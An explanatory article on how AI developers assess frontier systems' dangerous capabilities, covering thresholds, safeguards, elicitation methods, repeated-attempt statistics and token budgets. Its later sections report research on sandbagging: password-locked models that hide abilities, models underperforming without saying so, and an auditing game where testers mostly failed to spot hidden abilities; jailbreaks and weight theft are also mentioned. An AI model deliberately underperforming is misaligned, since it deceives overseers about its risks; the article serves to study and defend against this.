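# Assessing what an AI system can do as it changes, and judging whether it is safe

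## What a capability assessment is and why it has to be repeated

A capability assessment is a structured attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier developers, run these assessments mainly to learn whether a system could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. They test whether the system can help make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer networks, or carry out AI research with little human involvement. The results influence whether they release the system, to whom, and with what protections.

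The practice is only a few years old. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed that companies adopt policies on severe risks from frontier models, built around such tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that have since published such a policy.

A test result describes one system on one date, but the system keeps changing. Its developer retrains it, its users connect it to new tools, and outsiders work out better ways to instruct it. A reassuring result from the spring may no longer hold by the autumn, even if the test was done correctly.

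### The parts of a system

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how the network turns an input into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters and computing budget.

In a programming assistant, for example, the model itself only produces text. The company builds a scaffold around it, which is software that runs some of that text as commands, feeds the error messages back to the model and prompts it for the next step, perhaps two hundred times. The scaffold lets the assistant repair a faulty program, whereas the model alone can only suggest a repair for a person to try.

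Whether an AI system can repair programs can only be answered for a specific configuration, which is one exact combination of weights, instructions, tools, memory, filters and budget. An assistant with web access and an hour per job is one configuration. The same assistant without web access is another, and it may well score differently on the same test. The weights also change during training, and assessors call one fixed, identifiable version of them a snapshot.

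A safeguard is a measure that keeps an ability from leading to harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, and build others around it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names several safeguards built around the model, including "classifier guards", which screen the model's inputs and outputs, and access controls that exempt trusted users from the screening. A model that refuses to explain a laboratory procedure may still be able to explain it, and a user may get the explanation with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the refusal. Assessors therefore try to find out separately what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

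A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets one at the point where a system could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, explicitly requires the help to be meaningful compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The baseline matters because a model that repeats what a 2021 search engine would have found adds no danger, even if the text looks alarming.

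### From training to release

Testing a model takes time, and training teams keep improving it meanwhile, so developers do not always fix the weights before evaluating and releasing it. Some instead test a snapshot close to the final version, then use automated measurements to check that the later changes stayed small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers on its members' practice, describes this approach and acknowledges that the techniques are not yet reliable. If early signs suggest low risk, developers may also begin a limited release to outside testers and trusted partners before finishing their own evaluation.

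Waiting to assess a model until it is finished is risky. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that can act on its own could do damage inside the company training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages with separate protections, starting with isolated test environments during research.

A system's abilities come mostly from training, but people also add to them after release. A better prompt, a new tool, an improved scaffold or a larger computing budget can do this without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, does change them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better prompting or tools alone may enable a system to do things months after launch that it couldn't do at launch. Some systems also learn in use, for instance by keeping notes that carry over from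 one job to the next.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, covers knowledge that a malicious person might want in biology, chemistry and computer security, and LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research. (A benchmark is a standardised test that allows scores to be compared between models.)

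Agent tasks, which require the system to get something done over many steps, cost more to build and run. SWE-bench tests whether the system can write working fixes for real problems reported in software projects, while METR's RE-Bench sets research engineering problems and compares the system's solutions with those of human experts. Trials with human participants are even more expensive. Researchers give one group an AI system and another group ordinary resources, then compare how well they do.

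The same question set can support different conclusions depending on the argument it is used in, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments by that argument. Its first category is the relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer considered safe to release without special safeguards, the new model is presumably safe to release without them too, at least as far as biology goes. If the new model is about as capable as one the developer has made safe with particular safeguards, the developer can argue that applying the same safeguards would make the new model safe too.

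This takes days, and for a model well behind the frontier it is often enough. It helps least with the strongest model yet built, where the stakes are highest, because there is no stronger predecessor to compare it with. The developer must then estimate how close the model is to a threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that near a threshold a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress in a dangerous ability. Benchmarks also saturate as models improve, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. The test then no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to write a harder one. Old tests may also completely miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer through its screen.

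The second category, the bottleneck assessment, starts from the harm and works backwards. Experts in the field identify a step that stops most people who might attempt it, and assessors test whether the system removes that obstacle. The Forum's example is laboratory skill: if novices who want to make a biological weapon usually fail at the bench, the thing to test is whether the system can bring a novice through laboratory protocols. The reasoning has a simple mathematical core. If an attack requires steps 1 to *n*, then

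P(all steps succeed) ≤ min P(step *i* succeeds),

so the chance of the whole cannot exceed the chance of its hardest step. An assessor who shows that one necessary step remains very unlikely has bounded the risk without testing the others.

This reasoning holds only if the tested step is necessary. The experts may have chosen the wrong step, or there may be a way around it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but still helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. It also points out that an attacker can use two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at execution. A new tool may also remove the bottleneck later, even if the model doesn't change.

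A threat simulation assessment tests a large part of the threat from end to end, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials, so it does not rely on the assumption about bottlenecks. In the Forum's example, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. For threats that need no human attacker, assessors can put the system in an isolated network and see whether it finds and exploits unknown flaws in test software without guidance.

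These are the most realistic tests available, but they can easily be too small to detect a real effect. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and 10 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27, so the result is consistent with either no uplift or a large one. It would be true to report that the trial "found no significant uplift", but this would provide almost no reassurance. Well-run studies also tend to overstate the risk, because they give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. Because these studies are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically to gauge the risk from the current generation of models, and skip them for most individual releases.

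In principle, a developer starts with the cheap comparison, moves to the bottleneck test, and runs the simulation only if the model clears every bottleneck the experts can name. In practice, the Forum's members often run all three in parallel. The Forum's account comes from the companies whose models are being tested, so it is good evidence of how they think about assessment but weaker evidence of how thoroughly they carry it out.

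### What a developer does with the result

Safety policies turn a result into a decision in two stages. The developer first assesses the model's capability. If the model falls short of every threshold, the developer may proceed with its ordinary protections. If the model reaches one, the developer adds safeguards, assesses them, for example by paying people to try to break them, and decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable. In a later report on outside assessors, the Frontier Model Forum describes this process as typical of the industry. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place and the company had done a follow-up assessment.

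If a model is below the threshold, the case for releasing it depends on the capability tests being thorough. If they missed something, the model is released without the safeguards it needs. Above the threshold, the case depends on the safeguards, and the capability tests matter less. A developer that cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold may add the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds in each area of risk. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, must have sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it examined, though all twelve included some protections on release. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish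 how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The simple rule has become harder to apply in 2026. In February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its current policy no longer specifies in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations. *Anthropic’s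 RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the greater openness but observes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. OpenAI is also changing its rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Why one assessment is not enough

Conclusions about a model's capabilities can change within weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was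 the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the finding meant that stronger safeguards were required.

A system that passed its assessment and has been in use for months, with small changes every few weeks, is a harder case than Astra, which was known to be a concern. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to allow for improvements in the techniques available to outsiders, or to treat a result as having a "limited validity time frame".

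The programming assistant's developer assessed it in March and found it well below the threshold for cyberattacks. By September it had a new scaffold, web access and ten times the computing budget, and its score on a computer security test had risen from 40% to 55%. Anyone who reassesses it has to answer four questions.

- What can the system do now? The score of 55% is evidence about this, but it may understate what a determined user could get out of the assistant.
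- What changed? The gain might come from the scaffold, the budget or the web access. It might also come from the test, if the answers have meanwhile appeared online.
- Does the change matter in the world? Fifteen points on an exercise could mean that attackers can now break into systems that used to keep them out, or only that the assistant has become better at exercises.
- Is the system still safe? That depends on the first three answers and on the safeguards, which the developer chose in March for a weaker assistant and has to test again on this one.

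## What it means to say that a system can do something

The programming assistant's 55% on the security test measures its performance on particular tasks, with particular instructions and a particular budget. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it has the choice. Risk depends on both, and on who uses the system, which safeguards are in place and how much damage a success would do.

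Very different systems can get the same score. If success never happens without an attempt, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Suppose one model refuses 98% of requests for malicious software, but 90% of the programs it does write work. Another model never refuses, but only 1.8% of its programs work. Both produce working malicious software for 1.8% of requests. The model that refuses is more dangerous, because anyone who gets past its refusals may get working software 90% of the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability tests, used to find the hazard, from propensity tests, used to judge how likely the system is to act on it.

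Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. A standard formula from educational testing gives the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and more ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that propensities don't work like this, since too much can be as bad as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious system that takes the $10 does worse than it could, and so does a reckless one that gambles on the $500. They give each question a lower limit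 b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two curves:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The product peaks midway between the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the product reduces to the ordinary formula. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. But the questions were deliberately easy and covered tendencies such as preferring red to blue, so the results provide little evidence about the tendencies that worry safety researchers.

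### A definition built on attempts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the classical philosophical account of ability, on which someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. The entry also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve right now.

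Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the classical answer to AI models. The first step is to decide what counts as doing the task. For adding two-digit numbers, that means choosing a set of pairs to add and requiring the output to equal their sum. The choice is harder for most abilities that matter, and a benchmark uses one definition of the task, which may not match how the model is eventually used.

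They also require the system to succeed reliably. A program that outputs random text has some chance of producing any answer, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics.

Harding and Sharadin's next premise is that a failure under one set of conditions does not show that the ability is missing. An expert who can recognise a forged vase may fail to do so in a badly lit room. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. From these premises they derive the definition they think most practitioners already use: a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds.

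Harding and Sharadin reject this definition because a reliable success can still be a coincidence. A model instructed to answer "57" to every question will be right about 23 + 34. They cite a similar result from an experiment on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

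Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, its outputs reliably succeed when they are best explained as directed at the task. They call such outputs "trying", without claiming that the model intends anything. To check for trying, an evaluator changes the input. Changing "what is 23 + 34" to "what is 24 + 34" should change the answer, but rewording it as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this check and measures the success rate among the rest.

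Most of the difficulties concern what counts as an attempt. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so the check has few irrelevant details to vary. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot fully settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal computation. They also warn against relying on the result when a model attempts only a narrow range of requests. The problem is worse because a model may mostly attempt what it does well. The 90% figure in the malware example might then be a poor guide to how the model would do on the other 98% of requests.

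Perfect refusal training is another problem. If no prompt could get a model to attempt a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet Harding and Sharadin agree that people would want to say the training had removed the ability. Redefining an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying does not easily solve this, since Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that such theories share some of the older theory's problems. A possible repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a model that only writes text, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to write the texts that would perform the action, which makes having an ability a matter of degree.

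The definition also does not limit how long an evaluator may search for favourable conditions or specify what success rate counts as reliable. Harding and Sharadin let the rate depend on the ability, since even one situation in which a model produces something like hate speech may be a concern.

### Abilities behind the scores

Nobody can test every task, so some researchers try to infer a smaller number of underlying abilities from results on many tasks. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo co-authored much of this work, including the propensity study above. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) begins by objecting that average scores can't be used to predict whether a model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. Its example is DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics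 competition.

Their method first rates the questions, using rubrics the researchers wrote for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A system's success rate falls as each demand rises, and the point where it falls gives the system's level on that ability. If a task demands level 4 of an ability that the system has only at level 2, the method predicts failure and attributes the failure to that gap. Across 15 language models, predictors that used these ratings forecast success on individual questions better than the alternatives the researchers tried, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

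Zhou and colleagues also rate the volume of a task separately, so that an accumulation of slips isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. A system that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. A test that gives credit only for all ten makes the system look much worse at arithmetic than it is.

An ability profile still describes a model as the researchers happened to run it, so it understates the model's abilities if a better prompt would have raised the scores. The method makes it easier to extrapolate from tests to new tasks, but researchers still have to search for the favourable conditions in Harding and Sharadin's definition.

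### Was the ability there already?

A model that refuses a task still has the ability to do it, because refusal training mostly changes how often the model tries. Harding and Sharadin note that a little further fine-tuning undoes this training. A filter, by contrast, sits outside the model. If it blocked every harmful answer, the deployed system would lack the specific ability while the model kept the general one, like the tennis player without her racquet. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief would have the model without the filter.

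When a system can do a task only with a tool, the ability belongs to the system and the tool together. For example, a model that gets long multiplications wrong may still write correct instructions for a calculator. The model can then use a calculator, and the two together can multiply. An assessment of the model without a calculator would be right that it can't do long multiplication, but if connecting one takes an afternoon, that assessment will soon be out of date.

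Researchers can measure how much outside help contributes to a system's success. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) breaks a task into steps and compares a model's success on a step when given the correct result of the earlier steps, a wrong result, or no result. A system that succeeds only with the correct result can do the later step but not the earlier ones.

It is harder to judge whether a model already had an ability when the ability appears only after fine-tuning. Suppose a model fails a chemistry test, then passes after training on ten worked examples. Ten examples cannot contain all the chemistry it now gets right, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. If it needs a hundred thousand examples, the training may well have taught it the chemistry. Harding and Sharadin accept success after fine-tuning that takes little computing as indirect evidence that the original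 model had the ability, and suggest using the amount of computing to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly separates training that makes reachable behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can reach. No agreed number of examples divides the two, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise in both cases, so an improving score does not show which has happened.

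*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls an ability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal signals, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. But in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) studied models whose abilities researchers had hidden on purpose. On a programming task, only fine-tuning could bring those abilities out. A test limited to prompting and steering would have classified them as absent, although the researchers knew the models had them.

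A model may have an ability even if fine-tuning fails to bring it out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that a model might do better with its own non-human strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. For a safety assessment, though, how hard it is to produce the ability through fine-tuning matters more than whether the model had it all along. Almost anyone can write ten training examples, but very few people could assemble a hundred thousand expert laboratory protocols.

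### One success in a hundred tries

Someone who rolls a six was in some sense able to roll it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. A system that succeeds once in a hundred tries looks more like the dice player than like someone with that control, but even this low success rate matters if the system can try many times.

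If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the 17% and 0.5% rates in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using two programming problems and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in their test with one try at each, and 70.2% with a hundred tries at each.

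Applying the formula to the average of 28.8% would predict a success rate of almost 100% after a hundred tries. That is too high because the formula applies to one problem at a time, and Codex had almost no chance on some problems however often it tried. In an extreme case, a system that always solves one particular problem out of a hundred and never solves the others would score 1% after any number of tries.

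Chen and colleagues therefore worked problem by problem. They generated n = 200 programs for each, counted the number c that worked, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain at least one working program:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Repeated attempts at a single problem may also not be independent. If the software always picks the model's most probable next word, a hundred tries normally produce the same output. Chen and colleagues found that sampling more randomly worked better when they allowed many tries, because the programs were more varied. An agent that reads the error message after each failure may improve, in which case the formula understates its chances. Real targets can also react, for example by locking an account after five wrong passwords.

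Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Given a hundred tries at each problem, a version of Codex with extra training produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked one program per problem by the model's confidence, without running the tests, they got a working one for only 44.5%. Repetition helps an intruder, who knows at once when a break-in has worked, but not a patient who receives a hundred different diagnoses and can't tell which is right.

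The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a test in which the system never succeeds. If a system fails 100 out of 100 independent tries at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 3%. If the true rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The capability state

A capability state sets out what a system can do on one date. For each family of similar tasks f, configuration c and budget b, it gives

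s(f, c, b) = P(success on a task from f | c, b),

together with the uncertainty of the estimate. The budget covers the number of tries as well as computing time, and it can include the cost of fine-tuning. Part of the programming assistant's capability state might look like this, with invented results from 100 tasks in each row:

| Task family | Configuration | Tries per task | Success rate | 95% interval |
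|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty program | Standard | 1 | 82% | 73–88% |
| Break into a test server | Standard | 1 | 2% | 0.6–7% |
| Break into a test server | Standard | 100 | 41% | 32–51% |
| Break into a test server | With web access | 100 | 63% | 53–72% |

The intervals account for chance in the sample of tasks, but not for the possibility that a prompt or scaffold nobody tried would raise any of the figures.

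The term has no standard definition. *EverMine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for financial research, uses a "state" of capabilities to mean the agent's stored skills, tools and documents. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is closer to the meaning here. It sorts tasks by whether a model's chance of success with a fixed computing budget is practically zero, high enough to count as reliable, or somewhere in between. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) provides a precedent for grouping tasks into families. It defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a marking error.

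Ordinary users care about the reliable middle of a capability state. They run the standard configuration, usually once, and may not notice a wrong answer, so someone repairing a faulty program wants to know about the 82%. METR's time horizons serve a similar purpose by measuring how long a task the system can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

For safety, the 63% matters more than the 2%, because an attacker can choose the best configuration and the target that suits the system best, then repeat the attempt until it succeeds. Even the 63% is only the highest rate the assessors found, and the Singapore Consensus judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

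## How assessors try to find the most a system can do

A test score is a lower bound on what a system can do because assessors can try only some of the possible configurations. If T is the set they try and U is the set of everything a determined user could try, then

highest success rate in T ≤ highest success rate in U,

since every configuration in T is also in U. Assessors call the search for better configurations elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques. Assessors can write prompts that split a task into parts, give the model a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise each other's work. According to AISI, research puts the gains from such techniques on a par with using five to twenty times as much computing power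 in training.

The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured score can also be too high. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the assessors may have kept the luckiest of many results. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model would solve half of all such tasks in the long run with any of the prompts. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 63%. Assessors therefore need to test the chosen prompt on tasks they didn't use to choose it.

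### Practice tasks and held-out tasks

METR (2024) published guidelines for this procedure, mainly for tests of whether a system can do long tasks on its own. The goal is a score that reflects what people could plausibly get out of the system later, without assessors having to try every improvement themselves.

The assessors first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. They also build a scaffold that at least lets it reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks too long to fit in its context window. If the developer has several versions of the model or scaffold, METR wants assessors to test the one that performs best.

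The assessors then run the system on practice tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three types. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A trade-off failure has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry will lead to more mistakes.

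The assessors fix the spurious failures and make an honest attempt to fix the rest. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They run the held-out tasks only after this work is done. If a spurious failure occurs in these tasks, they may repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They count any remaining real failures as failures.

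Suppose the programming assistant from the earlier example fails 45 of 100 held-out security tasks. The assessors read the transcripts and find that it refused 8 of the 45 and that a faulty tool ended another 12. Counting all 20 as successes would raise the score from 55% to 75%. That is probably too high, since the assistant might have failed some of those tasks anyway. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model's abilities if assessors wrongly classify failures as spurious. Running the 20 tasks again takes more work but gives a better estimate.

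These judgements give a developer room to reach the result it wants. METR therefore treats a much lower score after excluding or repeating runs as a warning sign, and suggests that an outsider check the explanation for each failed run. Scores that vary widely across runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, also need investigating, because the task may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash. If scores on the practice tasks are far above those on held-out tasks, the assessors have probably fitted the scaffold to the practice tasks.

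A companion protocol from METR (2024) covers results near a threshold. If a developer needs 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. The calculation must also correct for the choice of when to stop testing, since a developer who keeps testing until the interval looks right will eventually get the result they want by luck.

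METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. Later assessors have kept much of the approach, though. AISI's checklist also covers baselines, pilot studies, leaks between practice and test data, and fixing glaring failures. AISI also asks its researchers to report the techniques that didn't work.

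### Removing refusals

Refusals are hard to avoid in tests of dangerous abilities, since developers train models to refuse these requests. The most direct solution is to test a helpful-only version, which lacks that training. If the model's weights are secret, an outside assessor has to get this version from the developer. Otherwise, the assessor has to spend time on jailbreaks and may record a refusal as an inability.

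Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee that it performs as well as it can. Taylor, Black and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, warn that training against refusals could accidentally teach a model to underperform without saying so. For example, instead of refusing to write a laboratory protocol, a model might write a poor one. Assessors who count refusals would see none and wrongly conclude that they were measuring the model's full ability.

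### Larger budgets

Developers and assessors measure an agent's budget in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. An agent uses many tokens because it typically rereads its earlier work at each step. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes private tests of hacking skills in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

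Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If the rate at budget b₀ is s(b₀), then over the range AISI tested

s(b) ≈ s(b₀) + g × log₂(b / b₀),

where g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so g would be about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The formula must fail eventually, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and many models level off long before that.

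In later work, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' estimated 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI says the longest task in that suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure depends partly on extrapolation. AISI also found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of its longest narrow tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can't reveal much more about them on this test.

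A fixed token budget leads assessors to underestimate a system most on long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even when comparing only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing, including those that could finish with more tokens.

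Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual budgets of five public benchmarks with larger ones. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six models and averaged the gains:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
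| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budget less than doubled in each case. On HealthBench the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, which is much better evidence of a plateau. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

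McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without it. Whether to allow feedback depends on the use being assessed. A hacking test should probably provide it, since a real intruder can see whether each attempt worked. For difficult factual questions, the score with feedback would overstate how much the model helps.

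Assessors can check whether they have stopped too early by plotting the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it applies only to the scaffold and the way of using tokens that were tested. The model might do better with several short attempts than with one long one.

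### Experiments with hidden abilities

Assessors normally don't know a system's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it elicitation has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured what the models could do with the password, then tried to recover that performance by fine-tuning without the password.

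On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information about how to answer. Training on one kind of problem often improved performance on other kinds too.

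The quality of the examples made a large difference. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its true ability, however many examples they used. This is a problem for testing the strongest models, because an assessor may not have a better model, or even a human expert, to supply the examples. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task and training strengthens whatever worked. This often recovered most of the hidden ability, but it did much worse in mathematics when the locked model's attempts were almost never right, since training then had little to strengthen.

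The locks were artificial, and a naturally hidden ability might be harder to recover. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned to hide it afterwards. The following year, in the study described earlier, Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning could recover hidden programming ability when prompting could not.

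In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by not telling the testers which models had hidden abilities. A "red team" at AISI prepared five models. Only two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless given a password. A "blue team" of three or four people had to find the underperformers.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five models correctly. It estimated a more than 90% chance that each honest model was hiding something, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. One honest model was a copy of a small model the team already had for comparison, with extra layers added that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected more from a large model and took its ordinary mistakes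 for deliberate ones.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on one correct example raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one of the honest models but became less suspicious of Oak, which it had earlier been right to suspect. The team finished with two correct out of five.

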